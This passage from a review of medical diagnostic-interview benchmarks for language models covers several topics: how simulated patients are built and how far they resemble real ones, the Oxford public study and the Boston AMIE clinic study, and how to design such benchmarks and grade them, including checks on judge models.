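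Part of the loss may come from chance rather than deference to the user. The models' output was partly random, and one error ended the conversation as a failure, so each extra turn added another chance to fail. Asking the model again with no new suggestion would show how often it changes its answer anyway. This problem doesn't affect the gap between the right and wrong suggestions in the table.

### Ways to check an answer

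Doctors check doubtful answers all the time, and a doctor model could do the same. Researchers have measured few of the possible checks.

The simplest check is to read the history back to the patient. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a system that interviews patients for a doctor and keeps a running summary, which patients review and correct before the doctor sees it. The system also hides its provisional diagnoses from patients so they can't adapt their answers to fit them. Reading back should catch misunderstandings, such as "three weeks" recorded as "three days", and may remind patients of something they forgot. It won't catch an invented symptom, because the patient will confirm it. None of the benchmarks described above tested whether reading back improves diagnosis.

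Asking again in other words can catch a guess or a slip. In the example of diseases A and B, suppose the patient says yes twice to the same question and the errors in the two answers are independent. The probability of A rises from 55% to 71%. Further yeses can't raise it above 77%, because even certainty about the symptom wouldn't settle the diagnosis. A "yes" followed by a "no" lowers it to 23%. If the patient would repeat any error, the second answer adds nothing and the probability stays at 55%. "What happens when you eat?" is therefore a better second question about the jaw than "Are you sure your jaw hurts?", because it is more likely to produce an independent answer. Luo and colleagues designed some of the vertigo patient's contradictions so that persistent questioning would resolve them, but they didn't compare models that asked again with models that didn't.

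A test result or a medical record comes from a source that doesn't share the patient's errors. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with A and 5% of people with B. Before the test, a model that accepted the patient's "yes" without question puts the probability of A at 77%, when the correct figure is 55%. A positive test raises these figures to 98% and 96%, so the mistake hardly matters, but a negative test lowers them to 27% and 11%, so the model's estimate is still far too high. In the neuroleptic malignant syndrome case, a list of prescriptions would have revealed the haloperidol even if nobody had asked about it. Luo and colleagues recommend such outside checks against fabricated answers, but their benchmark has no tests or records, so they couldn't measure the benefit.

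Another approach is to keep the doubt in the record, by storing "the patient reports jaw pain" instead of "jaw pain" and treating the patient's own diagnosis as one possibility among others. Marozzo and Liò's system for technical faults treats the user's guess this way. It stores the guess as a hypothesis and can adopt it only if an actual observation supports it. They ran the system on 10 faults, with and without a plausible but wrong guess from the user. With the wrong guess, the average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0 out of 100, and the system adopted the guess in two of the ten cases. The loss is small, but ten cases are very few, and they didn't run a system without this safeguard on the same faults, so the result doesn't show that the safeguard kept the loss small.

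Nobody in these studies tried to record doubt about a patient's answer as a number. A system that calculates its probabilities in a separate program, as MoBayes does, could include the chance of a false "yes" for each question. It would need realistic estimates of that chance, which probably varies by symptom and patient. If the estimates were too high, the system would ask honest patients unnecessary questions.

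The two checks with the largest measured benefits examine the model's reasoning instead of the patient's answers. They are the separate reader tested by Zuo and colleagues and the procedure by Feng and colleagues that reviews each proposed diagnosis. When five models working alone received strongly misleading evidence, they gave the wrong diagnosis it supported in 27.4 to 66.4% of cases before any corrective evidence arrived. With Feng and colleagues' procedure, they did so in 6.0 to 15.5%.

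The procedure requires the model to quote the patient's record, which keeps the model from inventing symptoms. It does not catch symptoms the patient invents, because a made-up headache appears in the record word for word and the model can quote it. The procedure would therefore probably help less with the patients in MedDialBench who fabricate symptoms. Trying it on those patients, with and without access to test results, would show how much of the 22-point loss a model can recover by reasoning more carefully and how much it can recover only by checking what the patient says.

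## How simulated patients are built, and how far they match real ones

A patient script contains less than a real person knows about their own body, so a doctor model will eventually ask about something the script doesn't cover. The reply then depends on how the researchers built the patient.

### Where the answers come from

The simplest method is to give a language model a written case and tell it to play the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues adapted the CRAFT-MD prompt for this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The prompt instructs the model to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words, and not "generate any new symptoms or knowledge". It has no instruction for facts missing from the case, so when asked about one, the model may answer no, say it doesn't know, or invent something despite the ban. Its answer may also change from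 one run to the next.

Other researchers first sort the case into a structured record. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. A language model copied each doctor's notes into fields for symptoms, history, examination findings and test results. It had to leave a field empty if the notes didn't mention it, rather than fill in a normal result. When the doctor model requests a test that isn't in the record, the program returns "unavailable". One record notes only that a brain MRI took place, so a model that orders the scan presumably gets no findings. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, sometimes as an impatient, forgetful or confused person. The patient's answers are less controlled than the test results, because the model and its instructions determine the reply when the doctor model asks about an unrecorded symptom.

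In MTDiag, the simulated patient's sentences are written before the interview. Chouayfati and colleagues used a model trained to write like a human chatbot user to prepare several sentences for each fact in a case, from the precise "I have been experiencing blurred vision" to "my wife says I seem confused". During the interview, a second model picks the sentence or sentences that best answer the doctor model's question. It can't add a symptom that isn't in the list, and people can review the whole list beforehand. It can still pick a sentence that doesn't answer the question. The paper doesn't describe a rule for questions that no sentence fits, and a model that always picks the closest one might answer a question about the jaw with a remark about the headache.

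*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses recorded conversations, drawn from 2,437 threads on a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer the public's questions. The study replays the patient's messages to a model one at a time, whatever the model replies. The messages are authentic, but the patient can't respond to the model. If the model asks about jaw pain, the next message may be a thank-you to the original doctor and a question about painkillers. Replay therefore can't test how well a model interviews, so Munnangi and Savage grade each reply against what the doctor wrote.

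This mismatch between the patient's follow-ups and the model's replies could make models look worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first message and 59.0 on the third. To test for this effect, Munnangi and Savage replaced the model's earlier replies with the doctor's, so that the patient's follow-ups made sense in context. Three of the five models then did worse, and only one clearly improved. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are harder, which fits the result, although models may also do better when continuing from their own replies.

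### When the case is silent

When the doctor model asks about something the case doesn't cover, the simulated patient's reply can change the diagnosis. Suppose again that diseases A and B have probabilities of 30% and 70%, and that a symptom occurs in 80% of people with A and 10% of people with B. The doctor model asks about this symptom, which the case doesn't mention.

| Reply | Probability of A afterwards (%) |
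|---|---|
| An invented "yes" | 77 |
| "I don't know" | 30 |
| "No" | 9 |

So a decision that has nothing to do with medicine can make the same patient look like a probable or an improbable case of A.

When a case doesn't mention a symptom, whether "no" is a fair reply depends on why the symptom is missing. The synthetic patients of DDXPlus, a set of 1.3 million cases that MTDiag draws on, exist only as records. If the record doesn't list a symptom, the patient doesn't have it, and "no" is correct by definition. A real doctor's notes can omit symptoms that the patient has. Suppose doctors write down 90% of the symptoms that patients have, but only half of those that patients don't have. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have A and 700 have B. The notes would omit the symptom for 54 of the patients with A, 24 of whom have it, and for 322 of the patients with B, 7 of whom have it.

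A "no" would then be true for 345 of the 376 patients whose notes don't mention the symptom, or 92%. But 54 of the 376, or 14%, have A, and neither reply leads the doctor model to that probability. "No" lowers its estimate too far, to 9%, and "I don't know" leaves it unchanged. The percentages are invented, but the direction of these errors should hold wherever doctors record the presence of a symptom more reliably than its absence.

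Replying "I don't know" when the script lacks the answer has other drawbacks. It is unrealistic when a real patient would know, for example, whether her jaw hurts when she chews, and it uses up a turn. It may also suggest that the question has strayed from the script, as repeated "unavailable" replies can in Hx2Dx. But a false "no" is probably worse for a benchmark, because it penalizes thorough doctor models, which get more false denials the more sensible questions they ask beyond the script.

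In their MTDiag cases, Chouayfati and colleagues mark the symptoms that a patient denies, which distinguishes them from symptoms that nobody mentioned. Researchers can then check whether a doctor model treats an unmentioned symptom as absent.

### Talkative patients

A simulated patient can also give away so much that the interview turns back into a full case. If a script has N facts, the interview has T turns, and the patient reveals at most k facts per reply, then

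coverage ≤ k × T / N.

If the patient's script contains 30 facts and the interview lasts ten turns, a simulated patient who gives one fact per reply can reveal at most a third of the script, however good the questions are, while one who gives three can reveal all of it. The interview loss therefore depends on how many facts the simulated patient gives per reply as well as on the doctor model.

None of these studies varied only how talkative the patient was, but Chen and colleagues came close. They ran 16 models on the same cases and varied which actions the models could take. When a model couldn't ask questions, it received the patient's information at the start, as if the patient had volunteered everything. Having to ask questions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on average, and having to order tests lowered it by another 7.0.

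The loss of 4.1 points is much smaller than the 24.8 to 36.5 points lost in Hx2Dx, where the patient answers only what the doctor model asks. Part of the reason may be that the doctor model had few symptoms left to find. Chen and colleagues' patients had 4.9 symptoms on average and mentioned 2.2 of them in their opening complaint. The prompt also listed the examinations and tests available for that patient, a hint that Hx2Dx doesn't give. The two benchmarks also use very different cases, so the patients' talkativeness explains only some of the gap.

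Besides slowing the flow of facts, the strict rule means that a patient who answers only the question never mentions the sore jaw in passing. A doctor model that fixes on migraine therefore has no chance of being corrected by an unprompted clue. Real patients do sometimes volunteer such clues. In Chen and colleagues' records, they opened with almost half of their symptoms. A patient who never volunteers anything is a good test of questioning, but probably a harder one than a general practitioner faces.

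Without such a rule, language models playing patients tend to talk too much. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 21 recorded interviews in which clinicians questioned actors about respiratory illnesses. They put the same questions, in the same order, to ten language models playing the same patients. The actors used 12.9 words per reply on average. GPT-4o (11.8 words) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) were close, but several models used around 40, and Mixtral-8x7B used 89.7. Two benchmarks with identical scripts could therefore report different interview losses because different models played the patient.

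### Faithful to the script, but not like a person

Audits of simulated patients usually check whether they stick to their script. Those built with some care mostly do, as in MedDialBench and VeriSim, but a simulated patient can follow its script and still be unlike any real patient.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. The researchers gave 17 models a level of depression to simulate, had them fill in the form, and compared each form with those of real respondents who had the same total. The main sample of real people included 41,714 adults.

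Matching the totals matters because patients can reach the same score in very different ways. One person with a total of 9 may have three symptoms nearly every day and no others, while another has all nine on several days. The study measures this variety by adding up the differences between two forms on each question, then averaging across pairs of forms. For these two people, the differences add up to 12.

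Simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score, depending on the model and questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, at least 99% of simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 62% of real respondents. The models seem to give every symptom the level typical of the severity in their instructions, which produces an average patient. This also inflates the total score. Models told they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12, which counts as moderate.

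Models avoid the answer "not at all" far more than people do, even people who are pretending. In an earlier study that the researchers reanalyzed, uninjured students tried to get money off their tuition by pretending to have trauma symptoms after an injury. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as truly injured students with the same total scores, while models playing a truly injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

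The serious problem for diagnosis is that simulated patients too rarely say they lack a symptom. The researchers had a program interview simulated patients and rate their symptoms. Patients who were given only a severity level had almost every symptom, so a program that rated every symptom as present would have scored just as well. When the researchers instead gave each patient a real person's answers, 18.8% of the first eight symptoms were absent. The interviewing program rated 96 to 98% of symptoms correctly, compared with the 81% that rating every symptom as present would have achieved. It also put 42 to 61% of these patients in the right severity band, but only 20 to 26% of those given just a severity level. The lower accuracy came from how those patients were simulated, but a benchmark would have counted it as the program's error.

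Giving models real symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the natural variety. Asking for variety in the prompt, adding a biography or using a larger model helped much less. The evidence comes from questionnaires and one scripted interview about depression. Most interview benchmarks avoid the worst of this lack of variety because their scripts list one patient's own symptoms. The problem should matter most where researchers give a model only the name of a disease. For example, a model told that it has giant cell arteritis would probably report headache, scalp pain and jaw pain, but Yakub and colleagues described a woman with arteritis who had none of these symptoms.

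Simulated patients also differ from people in how they talk. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human patients, using seven language models and two published methods to build the simulated ones. The human patients wrote 18 words per message, and the simulated ones wrote 64 to 319. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still describing their problem with little reflection on it. Simulated patients began to move past this stage around the third turn and often sounded positive by the fourth. At any given turn, 30 to 50% of human patients were emotionally neutral, but simulated patients almost never were.

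Hoang and colleagues had twenty mental health professionals compare pairs of conversations without knowing which setup produced them. The majority choice agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 92% of pairs, but all the pairs were at least four places apart in that ranking. The speed of recovery is harder to interpret because the simulated patients talked to a language model acting as counselor, while the human patients had talked to people. Some of the sudden optimism may therefore come from the counselor. The human conversations were also acted or crowd-sourced, not recorded in therapy.

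For physical illness, the closest comparison is with actors playing patients. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues found that the models stayed closer to the clinician's question than the actors did. On one measure of how similar question and answer were in meaning, the actors averaged 0.597 and the models 0.665 to 0.730. The models also used fewer interjections such as "um" and "well", with 0.48 to 0.96 per reply against the actors' 1.12. Actors are not real patients and work from a script, but if even they wander more than the models, a doctor model that has practiced only on simulated patients has had unusually easy conversations. In VeriSim, following a patient's tangent was the most common cause of failure.

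### What happened when 1,298 people used the models

These differences would matter less if simulated interviews still predicted how a model performs with people. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 UK adults in proportions that matched the national population.

Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The scenarios covered conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and included details irrelevant to the illness. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions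 for each scenario, and participants got credit for naming any of these.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the three models the scenarios directly and asked them the same two questions.

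| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone (%) | Mentioned one while talking to a participant (%) | Chose the right level of care, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the participants with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of those without one would have done so.

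The middle column shows two separate failures. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they read the scenario themselves. This resembles an interview loss, since the models had only the facts that participants typed. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their answer was at least another 34 points lower, so at most about half of those whose conversation contained one went on to name it.

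Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant described gallstones to Command R+ without saying where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o as a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache began suddenly, an important sign of such a bleed, but a model interviewing the first could have asked how the headache began.

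The participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the harm done by the conversation. A model asked for all relevant conditions is likely to list more than the average of 1.33 that participants named, and any match counted. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain would know more about it than the scenario contained and might try harder. These objections don't apply to the comparison between the groups, in which access to a language model brought no benefit.

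### Simulated users in the same study

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. Playing a person who had read the scenario, it asked one of the three models for help and answered the two questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations.

The simulated users did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. GPT-4o still has its medical knowledge when it is instructed to have none, so a simulated user can probably recognize a correct suggestion that many people would not.

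If simulation overestimated accuracy by a constant amount, it could still show which scenarios are difficult. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line across the ten scenarios for each model, predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, so a ten-point difference in simulation corresponded to a difference of two or three points among people. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, meaning no relationship. With only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide, but they all exclude a slope of 1.

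The simulated users were also nearly identical. For the level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario came out either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. If each conversation had an independent 57% chance of success, all ten results would match less than 1% of the time. The 300 conversations therefore contained little more information than 30 would have. *The Average Patient* also points to this lack of variety, which more runs can't fix.

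This doesn't show that every interview benchmark is misleading. In most of them the doctor model gives the diagnosis, but here the user did, so the second and larger failure has no counterpart in them. The patient was a single model with a short prompt, and both it and the doctor models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues say newer doctor models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people would do better with them. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies and changed its advice when patients played down their symptoms. That was a structured test, not a repeat of the study with members of the public.

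### AMIE with actors and in a clinic

Google's AMIE has done much better with people. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the full version of the study with actors. It has 159 scenarios, ten more than the preprint. Specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

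AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were again more accurate than the doctors' at every length from one to ten. The doctors usually listed about five diagnoses, which gave AMIE an advantage on the longer lists, but AMIE was also ahead on the first diagnosis alone.

Tu and colleagues then checked whether AMIE had asked better questions or drawn better conclusions. They had it diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' interviews, and it was about as accurate as with its own interviews. In both cases it was more accurate than the doctors. They also cut the conversations short at different points and found that AMIE and the doctors had both collected enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within about the first ten turns. AMIE therefore gathered information about as well as a doctor and interpreted it better.

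In the Hx2Dx transcript swap, by contrast, some models doubled their accuracy when they received a better interviewer's questions. AMIE may be a better interviewer than those models. The cases probably matter too, because the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes diagnostic puzzles, while the scenarios that actors perform may require fewer questions. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE coped with many personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English.

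Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version was Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional medical training, so it is a different model from the AMIE in *Nature*, though the two share some methods.

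AMIE leads the conversation. It takes the main complaint, then asks questions based on its current list of diagnoses and the information still missing. Before giving an assessment, it shows the patient its summary and invites corrections. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or upset, but never had to. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

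Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%. With about 100 patients, either figure could be off by six to nine percentage points by chance. Specialists who didn't know whose work they were rating found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

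The final diagnosis was not entirely independent of AMIE, because the transcript that the doctors received contained its list of possible diagnoses. If a suggestion influenced what a doctor looked for or wrote down, it would raise AMIE's score and make AMIE's diagnoses more like the doctors'. But the doctors could examine their patients and order tests, while AMIE had only the conversation. The study had no group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether the chat improved anyone's diagnosis.

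### Why the two sets of results differ

AMIE asked the questions, while participants in the Oxford study mostly decided what to say. Several of them asked mainly closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, and the model answered those. A person who doesn't know that the speed of onset matters may not mention it. AMIE is designed to address this problem by tracking what information is still missing, but neither study compared a model that leads the conversation with one that follows the user's lead.

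The patients also differed. The Boston clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study accepted only adults with a single complaint who were registered at the practice, had English as their main language, and could use a computer. It excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The Oxford participants were a cross-section of the public, and some of their scenarios called for an ambulance. The models solved nearly all the Oxford cases when working alone, so the Boston screening probably mattered less for removing hard cases than for selecting people who could describe one problem clearly in writing. Boston patients were also describing their own bodies, so they could answer questions that no scenario would have covered.

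The largest difference may be in the scoring. Brodeur and colleagues counted a success if AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues counted one only if the participant named a relevant condition afterwards. The models in Bean's study suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, with an average of just over two suggestions. The comparable figure for AMIE is 75%, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among its top three. The six-point difference means little because the patients, models and lists of acceptable answers all differ, but most of the apparent gap between AMIE's 90% and the participants' 34.5% comes from what each study counted.

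In Boston, a doctor saw every patient within days and decided which of AMIE's suggestions to believe, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to decide for themselves. Two more arms in the Oxford design would separate the effect of who leads the interview from the effect of clinician review. The model would lead the interview in one arm, and a clinician would read the transcript before anyone acted on it in the other.

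## How to design and score an interview benchmark

The builder of a benchmark makes many choices before the first interview, including what counts as a success, which explained much of the gap between the Oxford and Boston results. Some of these choices change the scores by more than the difference between two good models.

### Cases that an interview can solve

An interview benchmark should include only cases that a model can solve by asking questions. To build MTDiag, Chouayfati and colleagues filtered records of 425,087 hospital visits for patients who could plausibly have typed to a chatbot instead of walking into an emergency department. They dropped ambulance arrivals, patients who rated their pain above 8 out of 10, patients at the most urgent triage level, and visits without a diagnosis code. They kept the case of an admitted patient only if a discharge diagnosis matched one that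 the emergency doctors had already made, since a chatbot can't foresee what later hospital tests will find. Keeping one visit per patient left 68,346 cases.

These filters also remove important cases. People with bleeding around the brain would often rate their headache above 8 and be excluded, so the benchmark would rarely test whether a model catches such a bleed. Requiring a match with the emergency diagnosis removes the patients whom emergency doctors misdiagnosed, and a better interviewer would have the most room to improve on those cases. Chouayfati and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may skew the data in the model's favor.

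Luo and colleagues instead kept only the cases that at least one of their five tested models solved, and attribute the 22 unsolved cases to missing physical examinations or scans. But a case could also have been too hard for all five, and a sixth model able to solve it would get no credit. It would be safer to give the whole patient script to clinicians, or to models outside the test, and ask whether it supports the reference diagnosis.

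The builder also has to consider whether the cases were in the models' training data. Published reports are the main risk, and both Hx2Dx and MTDiag use them. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by generating new patients for each evaluation. Its program picks a disease from a medical knowledge graph, looks it up in an encyclopedia, and has a language model write a patient who fits the disease. Five clinicians reviewed 200 of the cases and judged 93.5% realistic. In 99.0%, neither the patient nor the test results gave away the diagnosis.

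A model can't have memorized a newly generated patient, but patients written from encyclopedia entries tend to be textbook cases. Some are also too easy to diagnose. One published ClinDEF profile describes a woman who bled severely after childbirth and already takes replacement thyroid and adrenal hormones, so a single question about her medication would point to a failing pituitary gland. A benchmark could include both published real cases and newly generated ones. If a model outperforms others only on the real cases, memorization is a likely reason.

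### The full case and the patient's rule

Once the cases are fixed, the builder can write the full-case prompt. It should contain exactly the facts that the simulated patient and the test program can release. Otherwise, the measured losses from the interview format can be negative, as in *KlinikeBench*. The same judge should grade the full-case and interview conditions.

The simulated patient needs a written rule for how to answer specific questions, open questions, several questions at once, and questions that the script doesn't cover. In *DIPSY*, a program matches the doctor model's question to one item in the patient's hidden profile and passes only that item to the model that writes the reply, so the reply can't leak a second symptom. If the question matches nothing, the patient either expresses uncertainty or denies the symptom. These replies affect a diagnosis differently, so the rule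 should specify which one to use.

The ClinDEF rule is much looser. The patient's prompt includes a description of its disease and an instruction to improvise when the record has no answer. The examiner program likewise writes a plausible result for any test, even one that Hx2Dx would report as unavailable. A doctor model can therefore get an informative result from almost any relevant test, which probably makes the interviews easier.

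The builder then has to check that the patient follows its rule. Luo and colleagues tried four models as the patient on two pilot cases, each with nine scripted behaviors such as hiding night sweats at first. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine and GPT-5.1 only two. A patient that cooperates when it should withhold facts makes every doctor model look robust. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) broke each patient record into single facts and used a program to catch and correct replies that contradicted them. With a simple prompt, the hallucination rate was 12.9%. Confining the patient to the listed facts cut it to 7.6%, and the program cut it to 4.9%.

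A competent interviewer may not expose a bad simulator. Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) compared four simulated therapy clients in *PatientHub*. The clients looked similar on consistency with a good therapist but differed with a deliberately dismissive one. The only client able to end a session left after an average of 5.1 of the 15 turns. A similar test for diagnosis would use a doctor model that repeats "tell me more" on every turn. If that brings out half the patient's script, the simulated patient is revealing too much.

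Swapping the model that plays the patient is another useful check. Tang and colleagues ran the same 15 doctor models against simulators based on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three rankings correlated at 0.946 to 0.964. This agreement supports the ranking but not the size of the interview loss, because a different simulator could raise or lower all the accuracies together without changing the ranking.

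### The turn limit and altered versions

Turn limits vary from 12 in MedDialogRubrics to 50 in Hx2Dx, and the limit can change which model scores higher. Gong and colleagues tracked what share of the questions experts considered essential each model had asked by each turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 52% by turn 9 or 10 and then leveled off. GPT-5 had asked less than 30% by turn 4, behind DeepSeek-R1, but had overtaken it by turn 9 and was still improving in the longest interviews.

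Benchmarks also differ in how they treat a model that reaches the turn limit. ClinDEF counts this as a failure, while Hx2Dx requires a diagnosis from the evidence gathered so far. The choice hardly matters if few interviews reach the limit, but it matters a lot for a model such as Llama 3.3 70B, which used an average of 19.4 of the 20 turns in DIPSY. A benchmark builder can avoid relying on a single limit by setting a generous one and also asking for a provisional diagnosis after, say, 5, 10 and 20 turns, in a separate call that doesn't affect the interview.

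The next step is to write altered versions of each case. The most useful are probably a patient who opens with a different true symptom, one who withholds facts and one who invents them, since earlier experiments found large effects for each. Each altered version should change only one thing, and an unchanged rerun should serve as the baseline. On a fixed budget, more versions mean fewer cases. Luo and colleagues ran 17 versions of 85 patients, or 1,445 interviews per doctor model. The same number of interviews would cover four versions of 361 patients, enough to detect much smaller effects.

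### Strict and lenient grading

Ravenda and colleagues justify partial credit partly by arguing that the journal's reference diagnoses are often extremely specific, down to the type of tissue, the organism or the gene variant. Doctors usually learn these details only from late tests such as a biopsy or culture. The strict counts for the interviews show how much the partial credit adds.

| Doctor model | Exactly correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Total (%) | Exact share of total (%) |
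|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.6 | 17.8 | 54.4 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.7 | 17.6 | 50.3 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.6 | 19.8 | 47.4 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 19.2 | 19.3 | 38.5 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 33 |
| Ministral 8B | 6.3 | 15.6 | 21.9 | 29 |

GLM 5.3 Flash falls from 54.4% to 36.6% when partly correct answers get no credit. The top four models keep their order, but Gemma drops from fifth to last. Removing partial credit also widens the relative gap between strong and weak models, because every model gets a similar number of partly correct answers. GLM scores about twice as high as Gemma with partial credit and about six times as high without it.

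Lenient grading can also hide part of the accuracy lost in interviews. If a model names giant cell arteritis from the full file but only "inflammation of the blood vessels" after an interview, the second answer lacks the detail that would prompt immediate treatment, yet the lenient score doesn't change. Reporting strict and lenient scores for both the full file and the interview would reveal this.

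Chouayfati and colleagues propose to measure how wrong a diagnosis is by how far it is from the correct one in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's disease classification. Mistaking giant cell arteritis (M31.6) for tension-type headache (G44.2) counts as a severe error because the codes are in different chapters. This method needs no judge's opinion, but diseases that are far apart in ICD-10 can be medically similar. "Arteritis, unspecified" (I77.6) is in the chapter on the circulatory system, so it would count as a severe error for giant cell arteritis, although a clinician would call it nearly right.

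Chouayfati and colleagues also propose grading errors by harm, with tiers for recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the true disease, delaying urgent care, and leaving out essential advice. The tension-headache diagnosis would fall in the second tier because the patient could go blind without urgent care. A benchmark that reports such delays separately would give developers a reason to make their models ask about red flags.

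### Checking the judge

A judge model that makes mistakes changes the scores in a predictable way. Let A be a model's true accuracy, m the share of correct diagnoses that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f.

If the judge's error rates m and f are the same in both conditions, the measured interview loss is the true loss multiplied by 1 − m − f. If both rates are 5%, a true loss of 30 points is measured as 27. If the judge is more lenient with one condition's answers, perhaps because they are vaguer, the measured loss could be too large or too small.

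Luo and colleagues checked their judge in two steps. They tried three models on 15 interviews that people had labeled, and all three got every diagnosis right. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that errs 18% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 15. They then had two of the models, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro, grade 220 interviews and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

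κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.882. If each judge accepted about 65% of the diagnoses, p_e would be 54.5%, so the two would have agreed on about 95% of the interviews and disagreed on about 12. This is good agreement, but two judges can make the same mistake, so a sample graded by clinicians is still necessary.

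The same judges did much worse at deciding whether false information from the patient had caused an error, with a kappa of 0.469. If each blamed false information in 30% of cases, they would have disagreed on about 22% of them. In the 15-interview pilot, GPT-5.1 graded every diagnosis correctly but identified the cause correctly only 20% of the time. Luo and colleagues treat the cause labels as exploratory. Their design allows a better way to find the cause, because each patient also has a cooperative version. If the model repeatedly diagnoses the cooperative version correctly and repeatedly fails on the fabricating one, the false information is the likely cause, and no judge has to infer it from the transcript.

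Judge models are also unreliable at assessing whether a simulated patient is realistic. Sabour and colleagues warn that the models' ratings can diverge from experts' ratings, or even reverse them, and do not claim that their own realism scores reflect clinical reality. High agreement with experts can also be misleading. In DIPSY, Claude Sonnet 5 and three clinical psychologists agreed almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99) on the simulator's quality. But their average ratings were all between 4.65 and 4.98 out of 5, so a judge that gave everything a 5 would also have agreed with the psychologists most of the time. Including some deliberately bad simulated patients would test whether the judge can recognize them.

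The model that grades the diagnoses should not also be one of the models tested. In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, retrieves the test results, grades the diagnoses and is also tested as a doctor model. Ravenda and colleagues report no comparison of its grades with clinicians' grades. If Gemini favored its own wording when grading, the effect might mostly cancel out in its interview loss, but it would still improve its rank.

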